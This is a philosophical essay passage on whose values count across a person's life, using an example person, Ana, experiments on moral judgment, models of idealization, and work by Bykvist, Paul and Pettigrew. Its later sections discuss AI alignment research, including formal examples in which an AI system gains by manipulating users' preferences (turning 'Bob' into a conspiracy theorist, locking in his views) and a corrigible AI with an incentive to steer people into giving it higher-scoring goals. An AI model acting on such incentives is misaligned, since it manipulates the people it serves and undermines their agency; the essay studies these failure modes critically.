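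Even this might not be a change of values. Many of the more consistent people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired of answering 60 questions at a time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone, and need to ask them for their reasons.

Some of the same researchers had done this in interviews, which they describe in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). While explaining their answers, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. Two of them reconsidered whether it should matter that a patient has dependents, which looks like a revision of a moral view. Another began to treat the number of hours a patient would be able to work as a sign of the patient's quality of life after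 the transplant. That seems to be a change of belief about what the number indicates, since nothing suggests that the participant's concern for quality of life changed.

This evidence suggests that most differences between one week and the next are noise in choices between options the person values almost equally. A few are considered revisions, and some may be drift among the least consistent people. We can therefore probably find out what Ana values at 45 by asking her once if she clearly prefers one option, but we might not be able to if she values the two almost equally. In that case, comparing her values at 45 with those she held at 25 would be even harder.

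### Over minutes

Ana's row with her brother was supposed to change her preferences for a day without telling her anything new. The best-known evidence that moods can do this is Valdesolo and DeSteno's *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (2006). They showed 79 people about five minutes of either a comedy sketch or a documentary about a Spanish village, then asked them about the footbridge dilemma. Ten of the 41 who watched the comedy thought it appropriate to push the man, compared with three of the 38 who watched the documentary. The researchers explained the difference by suggesting that amusement offset the bad feeling people normally get from pushing someone to his death.

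If the effect is real, it looks like a brief change in how much a consideration moved people, since the film contained no information about the dilemma. But the result depends on a handful of people, and nobody in the experiment answered in both moods. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is a rough minimum for the share of people who would answer differently after the other film. The share might be higher, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, a paper on the effects of how a case is worded, researchers can't accurately estimate how far an irrelevant influence affects judgment by comparing separate groups, and have to test the same person twice.

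Research on disgust shows why one should be careful with experiments of this size. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that people judged moral offences more harshly when they smelled something bad or sat at a dirty desk, at least if they tended to notice their bodily feelings. In another paper the same year, they reported that people judged more leniently after washing their hands or thinking about cleanliness. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) found that a bitter drink made moral judgments harsher.

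Later work gave these findings little support, so a bad smell in a room probably doesn't change a person's values. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated the two cleanliness experiments with several times as many people and found no effect. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies of disgust and moral judgment. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the bitter drink experiment in eleven laboratories, with more than 1,100 participants in total, and also found no effect.

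*The (un)reliability of moral judgments* surveys experiments on irrelevant influences and cautiously concludes that some people's judgments, in some cases, respond to things they shouldn't. How worrying this is depends on how many people and cases are affected.

The way someone asks a moral question may affect the answer more than the smell of the room does. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants. They found that which of two actions people treated as morally better could depend on the method of asking, even when the methods should have been equivalent. People may not have a settled ranking of the two actions, and may work one out when asked. Their values don't seem to change, since nothing happens to them between one method and the other.

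Recent answers can also affect the next one. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) repeatedly gave 179 people a version of the bridge dilemma, first raising and then lowering the number of lives that the sacrifice would save, or the reverse. Most people gave the same answer throughout. About a quarter either switched at some number of lives or gave answers that depended on whether the numbers were rising or falling. Switching at a certain number needn't be inconsistent, because a person may reasonably think that saving fifty people justifies one death but saving two does not. Dependence on direction, however, means that someone could answer the same question differently because of the questions that came before it.

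Bodily states have larger effects and can change what people want. In a study of 35 male students, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) found that sexually aroused men gave markedly different answers from unaroused men about what they would find attractive and how far they would go to get sex. They were also less likely to say they would use a condom. The sample was very small, and because the men were predicting their behaviour, their answers mix wants with beliefs about what they would do. But presumably the aroused men knew as much about disease and pregnancy as the others.

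In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. To separate the effect of hunger when choosing from that of hunger at delivery, they had some workers choose when they were likely to be hungry and others just after lunch, and scheduled delivery for one of the same two times of day. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over a healthy one, such as an apple.

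| | Hungry when choosing | Not hungry when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Snack arrives when they are hungry | 78 | 56 |
| Snack arrives when they are not hungry | 42 | 26 |

The rows differ because food is worth more to a hungry person. Only the difference between the columns bears on the choice of starting point. With the time of delivery held fixed, present hunger raised the proportion choosing an unhealthy snack by 22 percentage points for one delivery time and 16 for the other, although that hunger would be long gone when the snack arrived.

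Economists often explain such results as mistaken predictions. On that account, a worker who has just had lunch chooses the apple for next Tuesday afternoon because she can't imagine how much she will want chocolate then, so her hunger affects her belief about what she will want later. When the snacks arrived, the workers could change their minds, and many who had chosen something healthy switched to something unhealthy. They may have predicted their wants wrongly, but some may instead have known they would want the chocolate and chosen the apple because, with a full stomach, they cared more about their health. If so, they switched because what they cared about had changed, rather than because they had discovered a mistake.

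## Whether idealization removes the differences between starting moments

An office worker who picks chocolate when she is hungry and an apple after lunch might pick the same snack both times if she were fully informed and had time to think. If idealization also removed the larger differences between a person's selves, it wouldn't matter which self we started from. The idealizations would converge, meaning that they would reach the same values from different starting points.

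### Three simple models

Let x be the weight Ana gives to achievement over family ties, from 0 (only family counts) to 1 (only achievement counts). Each round of idealization, perhaps a year of learning and reflection, replaces x with a new value x′. Suppose Ana should take the post abroad if her final x is above 0.5.

In the first model, x′ = 0.5x + 0.3. If Ana starts at 0.9, she moves to 0.75 and then to 0.675. If she starts at 0.2, she moves to 0.4 and then to 0.5. Each round halves her distance from 0.6, so she approaches 0.6 wherever she starts, and after seven rounds the two values are less than 0.01 apart. She would then go abroad under all five views about the starting point. This requires enough rounds, though, because after one round she would still stay at home if she had started at 0.2.

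In the second model, x′ = x. Ana may learn a lot, but nothing she learns changes how much she cares about either thing. Her idealized values therefore differ between starting moments exactly as much as her original values did. We assumed something like this whenever we gave her full information and left her scores unchanged.

In the third model, x′ = 3x² − 2x³. A start at 0.6 climbs to 0.648, then 0.716, and approaches 1, while a start at 0.4 falls to 0.352, then 0.284, and approaches 0. Reflection might work like this if someone who leans slightly towards achievement mostly notices reasons in its favour. Even starts at 0.51 and 0.49 end up at opposite extremes, and a bad night's sleep could account for a difference that small. But two starts on the same side of 0.5 still converge, so if a person's slices all lean the same way, idealization would lead towards the same values from any of them.

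The table shows Ana's weight after two rounds.

| Starting weight | x′ = 0.5x + 0.3 | x′ = x | x′ = 3x² − 2x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.716 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.284 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.030 |

### Agreement that comes too easily

The rule x′ = 0.3 would bring every start to 0.3 in a single round, as a skilled brainwasher might. So convergence alone doesn't give the result any authority. Even in the first model, the final 0.6 depends only on the rule. If we changed the 0.3 in that model's rule to 0.1, Ana would end up at 0.2 and stay at home, whatever she cared about at the start.

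The writer who imagined consulting a ghost version of himself raises a related worry by asking what an ant would value if it had full information. We would have to add so much to the ant that the answer would hardly be the ant's. He also imagines an idea so infectious that every version of him adopts it on the way to full information. His idealized selves would then agree completely, but they might all have gone wrong. Similarly, if Shemmer's labourer at 25 and at 60 both learned mathematics and fell in love with proofs, they would agree about a life that has little to do with either of them.

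A subjectivist therefore needs Ana's slices to converge because of something about Ana. Let c be the weight that her own temperament and attachments favour, and suppose each step of idealization replaces her current weight x with x′ = 0.5x + 0.5c. She settles at c, and a neighbour with a different c settles somewhere else. If c stays the same all her life, every starting moment leads to the same result. But suppose c is 0.75 when she is 25 and 0.45 when she is 70. If her starting weights at those ages are 0.9 and 0.2, idealization shrinks the gap between them from 0.7 to 0.3, but her two selves still reach different decisions.

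### Reasons to expect convergence

Much disagreement rests on mistakes, which Yudkowsky gives as one reason to expect different people's extrapolated wishes to agree. Some disputes come from different guesses about simple facts, and others from poor solutions to practical problems. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it. Other disputes come from impulses that would matter less if we were more like the people we wish we were.

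These reasons seem to apply better within one life than between strangers. Ana at 25 and Ana at 70 share a body, much of their temperament and many memories. The surveys of adults also found that people's values were fairly stable over three or four years. This is some evidence for a lasting c, though that is a short time compared with the 45 years between the two Anas.

Shared human nature is another reason to expect Ana's informed selves to agree. At nearly any age, people want company, some freedom and relief from pain, so her informed selves would probably agree that a life without these would be bad for her. But Ana has to decide how to balance family against achievement, and human nature could make her care about both at every age without fixing that balance. It could even make the balance change with age, if people tend to want novelty when young and familiar company when old.

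Yudkowsky also points out that some wishes cancel out, as when two peoples hate each other, while others reinforce each other, as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's did because both men loved everyone. He calls this reinforcement coherence, and it can be easier to achieve than convergence because different wishes may still be compatible. A job with long holidays could satisfy both Ana at 25, who wants to see the world, and Ana at 70, who wants her brother to be well. She needs her selves to converge only when the options exclude each other, as with the post and staying at home.

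The ghost essay accepts that convergence may happen, but gives a reason to doubt that full information would produce it. On the view of values that attracts most subjectivists, facts can't determine what a person should want for its own sake, and this is still true if she knows all of them. Suppose Ana knows exactly how lonely her brother would be without her and how absorbing she would find the work. She still has to decide how much each matters, and she may decide differently at 25 and at 70. Full information would remove only the differences between these ages that came from false or missing beliefs.

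Adding Ana's wish to be a better person could reduce the differences between her starting moments or increase them. In an example of Yudkowsky's, someone can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer, so becoming nicer would settle where he ends up. But Yudkowsky also says that uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. This is more like the third model, since a small difference in whom Ana hopes to become could lead to a very different life.

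The procedure itself may also favour one stage of life. Yudkowsky says that extrapolating someone could include seeing what she would think after growing up for fifty years. Ana at 25 might then reach something like the outlook she has at 70, simply because we had aged her. The agreement would be real, but including ageing gives older selves an advantage, and someone who thinks people grow timid with age would object to it.

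### The order of learning

Suppose Ana reads two books. A memoir by an explorer moves her halfway towards caring only about achievement (x′ = 0.5x + 0.5), and a novel about an estranged family moves her halfway towards caring only about family (x′ = 0.5x). She ends up with these weights:

| Starting weight | Memoir, then novel | Novel, then memoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.725 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

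Reading both books shrinks the gap between the two starts from 0.7 to 0.175. But the order in which she reads them changes the result by 0.25 from either start. Whichever age we start from, she should stay at home if she reads the novel last and go if she reads the memoir last. This is path dependence, where the same information leads to different values depending on how it arrives.

Averaging the results of the two orders would remove this arbitrariness, but the average is 0.6 from the first start and 0.425 from the second, so her selves would disagree again. Rereading the books in turn wouldn't help either, because her weight would eventually alternate between about one third and two thirds, depending on which book she had just finished.

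A defender of idealization can reply that a fully rational person wouldn't give extra weight to the last book she read. We could reasonably add that to the procedure. But earlier experiences also affect what people do next and how they understand it. The ghost essay describes someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and begins spending time with libertarians. If he later read everything he had missed, these events would still affect how he understood it. It is hard to call that a bias without first deciding which order of experiences would have been right.

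### Spread and muddle

Coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to follow our wishes where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", so it needs an account of what to do when the extrapolation diverges. Yudkowsky uses the question of whether you will want a banana tomorrow to distinguish two kinds of problem.

Spread means that your extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. For example, there may be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to calculate. Muddle means that your wishes contradict each other. If you got a banana, you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get one, you would complain that you had wanted one.

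If someone is muddled all her life, choosing a better starting moment won't remove the muddle. Spread among runs from the same starting moment can also make the choice of moment less important. Suppose that idealizing Ana at 25 leads to the post in 60 per cent of runs, and idealizing her at 45 leads to it in 40 per cent. Two runs from the same age would disagree 48 per cent of the time, while a run from each age would disagree 52 per cent of the time. Choosing the age would settle very little, because most of the disagreement would remain.

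Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made. If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. He accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and thinks forcing an answer would be a serious error. He would allow only a small search among plausible definitions of "want" for one that gives a coherent result, since a long enough search could find agreement almost anywhere.

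Yudkowsky also suggests treating warnings differently from positive advice. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He later downgraded these rules to possible extras in the same essay, but the idea is also useful for one person. If Ana's idealized selves disagreed about the post, she could ask the firm to hold it for a year and avoid selling her flat, though this wouldn't tell her what to do when the year was over.

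If Ana's idealized attitudes diverge, an AI can stop and report that it has found no answer. Divergence is more serious for an idealizing subjectivist because, if no starting point has priority, there may be no fact about whether the post is more valuable relative to Ana.

### An advisor who has lived every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is "unworkable", partly because a person's idealized selves may give conflicting advice. We could answer that full information would bring these selves into agreement, but that is a substantial claim and would need a defense.

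His other objections make this claim harder to defend. Sobel thinks that we can't properly assess some lives without experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Ana's advisor has to compare a life spent entirely in her home town with a life of constant travel. The order in which she experiences them affects the comparison. If she travels first, she will live in the town knowing what she is missing, which the actual Ana would not know if she never left. If she lives in the town first, she may be homesick when she travels.

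Amnesia might solve this problem. The advisor would forget each life before living the next, then remember them all at the end. Sobel doubts this would work. Suddenly remembering a life, with an outlook formed by many others, may be very different from living it with the outlook she had at the time. Even with perfect memories, the advisor might be unable to judge what each life was worth to the person living it. The process might also drive her mad. We could require her to stay sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Ana to speak for her would come through it sane.

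Sobel also worries that an advisor who has known a much better life might think the actual person would be better off dead. Similarly, the former self of someone with severe brain damage might see only how much she had lost and think she would be better off dead, though her life might still be worth living.

This last worry has a fairly good answer. People often judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and losses usually hurt more than equal gains please. An advisor who compared Ana's possible lives with each other, instead of with the advisor's own, would not see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. And if the advisor's condition really were so much better, the obvious advice would be to raise Ana to it.

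The objections about experience are more difficult. One reply is that an advisor needn't live a life to judge it. We can know that a heroin addict thinks heroin is wonderful without treating his opinion as a reason to take heroin. The advisor could likewise know how each life would feel and what it would make Ana want, and judge all of this by the values Ana has now, without needing amnesia.

But this reply makes the starting moment more important. If the advisor judges every life by Ana's present values, an advisor based on Ana at 25 will judge by different values from one based on Ana at 70, as in the model where x doesn't change. If living a thousand lives transforms the advisor instead, it may hardly matter which age she started from, but then it is unclear why her preferences should have authority for Ana at any age.

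Another reply is that Sobel asks for too much precision. We can tell that a day spent with a good book is better than a day spent being attacked by baboons, although we haven't lived through either day as somebody else. An account of a person's good can also be vague in places, as the word "bald" is. This reply is fair for easy cases, and it may be enough to show that full-information accounts aren't useless, but it doesn't show that every pair of lives can be ranked. The choice of starting moment matters mostly in hard cases, because Ana's selves would agree about the easy ones anyway.

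A parliament of versions avoids the amnesia problem because each version lives only one life. But no member has the experience needed to compare all the lives, so well-informed members could still disagree.

### An advisor with no personality

In Norlin's account, Rosati objects that choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. The ice cream choice is easy to imagine because eating either flavor leaves your tastes as they were. Choosing between the two lives means choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

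In Ana's case, this suggests a result that none of the three models includes. An advisor who could fully share both Ana's longing to leave at 25 and her attachment to home at 70 might have no x. Idealizing from either age would then produce the same advisor, but that advisor would have no advice to give Ana.

Beaulieu replies that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate different outlooks. Ordinary people can do this to some extent. Ana at 45 remembers how exciting the idea of living abroad used to be, and she can take that seriously without feeling it again. But remembering an outlook isn't the same as having it, and Ana now prefers to stay at home, even as she remembers. Memory gives the advisor a stable personality only because she keeps the personality she started with.

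Rosati's argument applies to accounts on which the advisor knows everything about the person's options. Norlin would avoid the problem by requiring the advisor to know only what the person is capable of knowing, and he thinks Rosati might accept such an account. This would keep the advisor recognisable, but what Ana can grasp depends on her age. At 25 she may be unable to understand what it is like to lose a parent, and at 70 she may have forgotten what it is like to be bored by everyone she knows. Her slices would then receive different information as well as starting with different values, so they would have less reason to converge.

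Norlin notes that one can accept full information and still be a relativist. People tend to associate full information with a viewpoint from which things look the same to everyone, but it doesn't imply one. Likewise, within one life, giving all of Ana's selves the same facts doesn't guarantee that the facts will matter to them in the same way.

### An untested question

No study appears to have tested whether information or reflection reduces the differences between a person's views at different times. Studies of repeated moral judgments come closest, but they didn't measure whether people's answers came closer together after they received relevant information or had time to reflect.

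An experiment could test for convergence over short periods. Researchers could ask the same people about a difficult choice twice, some months apart, and have a randomly chosen half study the facts and think for several hours before each answer. If the two answers were closer together in that half than in the other, this would be some evidence for convergence. The researchers would have to rule out a reduction in careless answers, which could have the same effect, and keep people from repeating what they remembered saying the first time.

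We would learn little about Ana at 25 and Ana at 70 even from a clear result, because researchers can inform a 70-year-old but can't go back and inform the woman she was at 25. They could follow a group of people for decades and ask for their informed views at each age, but an afternoon with a briefing pack would still leave participants far from fully informed. Some of the differences between a person's selves rest on mistakes, so the most plausible guess for now is that idealization would remove some differences and leave others, though nobody knows how much would remain.

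## When the choice decides which later selves exist

The example so far has given Ana the same values at 70 whether she moves to Lisbon at 45 or stays near her brother. That was a simplification, because 25 years in one place could leave her caring about different things than 25 years in the other. Pettigrew cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. So Ana's choice at 45 determines which of two possible Anas will exist at 70.

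This makes it hard to consult her later selves as a fixed group. If only the Ana who will actually exist has a say, we need to know what she will choose at 45 before we can work out what she ought to choose. If both possible later Anas have a say, one who will never exist helps determine what is valuable for the one who will. Idealizing doesn't tell us which to include, since we could apply the procedure to either.

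### A marriage she would regret either way

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who is considering marriage and knows she will regret whatever she does. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that hers falls short, and prefer being single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will prefer being married. Some invented scores:

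| | Marriage | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Her married self | 4 | 6 |
| Her single self | 6 | 4 |

Each outcome produces a self who thinks the other would have been better. Adding the columns doesn't help, because both come to 10.

Bykvist also gives the opposite case, in which a philosopher can take a job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. If the better life is the one he prefers in the life he actually leads, then life in Oxford is better for him only if he chooses it. He would therefore have to know what he was going to do before he could work out what he should do. Bykvist argues that by then the philosopher would have nothing left to deliberate about.

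Full information might remove the problem for some people. A single man who learned that he would dislike being married might stop wanting to marry, because he saw no point in a marriage he wouldn't enjoy. But this works only if his wish to marry is conditional on his still having that wish later. Bykvist points out that ideals usually aren't conditional in this way. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years' time wants this even for a future in which he has become a contented liar. If the woman thinks marriage is sacred, learning that she will stop thinking so gives her no reason to stop now.

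### Why preferences and desires can conflict

Bykvist thinks changing preferences cause a deeper problem for theories that base a person's good on what she wants. Two principles seem natural on such theories. One is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The other is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, the first is better for her.

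To see how they conflict, let a positive score mean that she favours a life, a negative score that she dislikes it, and zero that she is indifferent. Bykvist's argument uses these numbers, though he doesn't attach them to a marriage:

| | Single life | Marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Her single self | 0 | −2 |
| Her married self | 8 | 6 |

Both selves prefer single life, so by the second principle it is better for her than marriage. But she would be indifferent to single life if she led it, so by the first principle it isn't good for her, whereas marriage would be. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so the two principles contradict each other. Showing this doesn't require comparing how strongly the two selves feel.

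Bykvist gives up the second principle. He would compare what the single self feels about single life (0) with what the married self feels about marriage (6), and conclude that marriage is better for her. He ignores the numbers off the table's diagonal because he thinks it irrelevant how she would have felt about a life she never led.

Another of his cases supports this. Suppose she would detest one life and love another, but each self would feel the same about both lives. The self in the first life rates both −20, and the self in the second rates both 20. Neither self has a preference, and each column adds up to 0, but surely the life she would love is still better.

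On the first table, the diagonal gives 4 for marriage and 4 for single life, so neither is better for her. That seems reasonable. Now suppose we raise the married self's scores to 5 for marriage and 9 for single life. Marriage wins 5 to 4, although her married self would regret it more than before. Bykvist would answer that a person's attitude to her life as a whole already includes any regret she feels in it. He must also assume that a 5 from one possible self means more than a 4 from another, which is the problem of the common scale again.

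The diagonal can also favor a life just because choosing it would change what the person wants. Suppose a clinic offers Ana a treatment that would leave her blissfully content to sit and listen to her fridge. Ana at 45 gives that life a 1, but the treated Ana would give it a 10, and only the 10 is on the diagonal. Bykvist assumes that the desires in his tables have already passed some test, such as being rational, autonomous and authentic, and the treated Ana's might fail it. But the diagonal would then depend on that test to rule out the treatment. Bykvist says that his solution doesn't deal with the creation of new desires or with conflicts across time.

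### Choosing what one cannot imagine

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) made choices of this kind a large topic in philosophy. Paul distinguishes epistemic transformation from personal transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* illustrates both with the example of falling in love for the first time. The person learns what it is like to fall in love, which she couldn't have learned any other way, and this is the epistemic change. Falling in love may also change what she cares about and how she wants to live, which is the personal change.

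Paul's premise is that to choose an experience rationally, a person needs to know how valuable it would be for her. *Transformative Experience*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains the argument with the example of someone who could become a vampire. She can't know the value of being a vampire without knowing what it is like, and no human experience is similar enough for her to learn this from it. Paul thinks the problem is "doubly serious" because becoming a vampire may also change her preferences.

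If ignorance were the only problem, someone who can't imagine having a child might manage it by asking parents how satisfied they are. But parents will answer from the values they acquired by becoming parents, which is the second half of Paul's problem. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether a rational decision should rest only on a person's present preferences when she can foresee that they will change.

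The idealization procedure is supposed to give childless Ana full information, including what it is like to love a child of her own. If she can learn this only by loving one, the procedure has to turn her into something like a parent. It would then output a parent's values, even though it started from a woman without children.

Paul suggests that a person choose according to whether she wants to find out what the new life would be like. This way, she doesn't have to predict the value of the experience. But the curiosity belongs to the self who is choosing, and she might be very curious about a life she has good reason to avoid.

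### A group whose members depend on the choice

When Pettigrew was deciding whether to adopt, the selves he had to consider depended on what he did. If he adopted, they would include a father. His weighted average therefore covers different selves for each outcome.

Suppose a man now gives childlessness a 6 and adoption a 4. If he adopts, his later self will give fatherhood a 9, and if he doesn't, it will still give childlessness a 6. Let w be the weight on his present self's ratings, with the rest on his later self's. Adopting is worth 4w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 5w, and staying childless is worth 6, so he should adopt if w is below 0.6. It can therefore be rational for him to adopt a child he doesn't currently want, but it isn't irrational to refuse.

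This result is believable for adoption. But the same man could also be offered the fridge treatment, which he now rates at 1 and would later rate at 10. Its value is w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 9w. If his present self and four later selves have equal weight, w is 0.2, so the treatment is worth 8.2, adopting is worth 8 and staying childless is worth 6. Counting more later selves equally lowers w and raises the treatment's value further.

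Pettigrew can give less weight to later selves who have little in common with the present one. If the treated selves together had a weight of only 0.1, the treatment would be worth 1.9. But a new father may also care about very different things than he did before, and the same discount would then apply to him. The discount depends on how much a person's values have changed, but the treatment seems wrong because of how it changes them.

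*Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, a draft posted online, runs into this problem when it applies Pettigrew's theory to corrigible AI, which lets people change its goals. The draft proposes an AI that counts the satisfaction of whatever goals it might come to have, so it has no reason to resist a change. But such an AI would gain by manipulating people into giving it goals that yield higher scores. The draft suggests penalizing either higher-scoring goals or actions that take more effort. The first penalty would count against the fridge treatment, but also against the father, since he gives fatherhood a 9.

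### A model of a person whom an AI can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote, Siththaranjan, Russell and Dragan study the same problem when an AI system makes the choice and a person changes as a result. They adapt a standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process. Their version has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
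- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, a rule giving the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current states and the AI's action
- R_θ, a reward function for each cognitive state θ, which scores every step the AI might take

A person in one state can score an action that the AI would take when she is in another. For example, a sober man may have firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan for the AI is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of those reward functions count.

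In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If it stops showing them, he goes back to normal.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the AI acts three times. Under real-time reward, Bob scores each step by his values at that step. The total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if the AI shows him the theories every time, and 30 if it does nothing. Under final reward, he scores all three steps by his values at the end, and under initial reward, by his values at the start.

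| Objective | Never show theories | Always show theories |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward, starting from ordinary Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Initial reward, starting from influenced Bob | −300 | 300 |

Real-time and final reward therefore favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Final reward does so even if the AI acts only once, because the influenced Bob then judges the action that influenced him. Initial reward protects ordinary Bob, but if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist at the start, it would favour keeping him one. If he recovered, the AI would try to reverse his recovery. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the AI periodically might not help, since the Bob it had kept unchanged would still say he wanted to stay a conspiracy theorist.

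Under real-time reward, whether changing Bob is worthwhile depends on how long the AI expects to deal with him. Changing him scores 110 points less than doing nothing on the first step and 90 more on every step after that, so it lowers the total over two steps but raises it over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a change is permanent. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any the unchanged person could reach, real-time reward will favour the change over a long enough period. A shorter period doesn't always protect people, because an AI that looks only one step ahead may show someone clickbait that pleases her today and leaves her disillusioned later.

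### Initial reward can change people too

Judging by the initial self can require an AI to turn a person into someone who no longer has his initial values. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. By Derek's initial scores, the AI should make him a poet and keep urging him on, even though he scores each step at −10 once he is a poet.

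Under final reward, the best plan for Derek is stranger. The plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, apparently because he regains his old ambition just in time to approve of the poems. Real-time reward leaves him alone, which is probably the best of the three outcomes, but it did worse than initial reward by Bob's original values.

Carroll and colleagues consider five more objectives. The first uses the values the person would have had at each time if the AI had done nothing. It avoids harming Bob but still makes Derek a poet. The second maximizes real-time reward on condition that the person's values develop as they would have without the AI, so the AI couldn't act as a teacher or therapist. The third counts only the next step. The fourth picks one privileged reward function and uses it throughout. They class coherent extrapolated volition as an objective of this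 fourth kind, and note that nobody has shown how to reach the ideal state of mind it refers to. The fifth is the test of unanimous approval that Ana's move abroad failed, and in Bob's case only inaction passes it.

No formula of this kind could be right every time, even if we knew the scores perfectly. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy she will wish the AI had given it. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the scores has to treat them the same way.

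Another of their examples shows how far real-time reward can depart from what a person wants. Her original self gives inaction 5 and being changed 0, and her changed self gives them 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the AI did nothing. Over ten steps, though, inaction scores 50 and changing her at every step scores 180, because the changed self scores both options higher. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust real-time reward as an objective. Bykvist's diagonal would also rank the changed life higher, by 20 to 5, and he accepts verdicts of this form.

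The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Bykvist asks which life is better for her, while Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI should do to her. She might be better off after the change even if it is neither valuable relative to her present self nor permissible for anyone else to bring about.

### What later papers propose

Work published in 2026 has shifted from asking whose preferences an AI should satisfy to asking how AI shapes those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* argues that people partly form their preferences through their dealings with AI systems. If so, a high rate of satisfied preferences doesn't show whether a system respects people's agency or has taught them to want what it offers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran, also from 2026, that alignment should be about "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution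 of human preferences".

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also describes the opposite danger. An assistant that adapts to a user's recorded preferences may keep reinforcing them. If millions of people use such assistants, Bob's lock-in could happen on a much larger scale, with society's values changing more slowly than they otherwise would.

One possible remedy is to keep the AI up to date with what the person wants. The essay *static vs dynamic alignment* contrasts an AI that serves what someone wanted when it was trained with one that serves what she wants now. It describes the second as preferable but the first as more likely. An AI that served Bob's current wants would respect his recovery if he recovered. It would also go along with his conspiracy theories once he had them, so it needs a further rule about how he may come to have them.

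### Which views an easily pleased self could satisfy

Under the present-self view, the fridge treatment scores badly if we ask Ana only once, before she has it. She gives it a 1, and her later bliss counts only as much as she cares about it now. If we ask again afterwards, the treated Ana is the present self, and she gives it a 10. So the view protects against such treatments when we use it to evaluate a choice from before the change, but not when we look back on the choice or add up the verdicts of each successive present self. This protection can also be a fault, as it was when the view required the influenced Bob to stay influenced.

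On the whole-life view, the treatment creates later selves who favor it, and their preferences count. We could exclude any self who wouldn't exist under every option, but that would leave only Ana's past and present selves. We could instead count only the later selves she would have if nobody interfered, as one of the objectives for Bob does. But that doesn't help if Ana is choosing between Lisbon and home, because each option leads to different later selves and neither is what happens when nobody interferes.

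The competent-moment view ought to exclude a woman who only wants to listen to a fridge, but whether it does depends on the test of competence. She might still understand information and reason well, so she could pass a purely cognitive test. A test based on experience is even easier to exploit. The treated Ana has tried both lives, and so has a vampire who remembers being human, while the person deciding has tried only one. If having tried both lives makes someone a better judge, anyone can produce a judge who favours a change by making the change first.

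The preferred-self view gives different answers depending on whose preference we use. Ana at 45 would not choose the treated Ana as her judge, but the treated Ana would be delighted with herself. If the resulting self's endorsement is enough, the treatment passes because it creates the self who endorses it.

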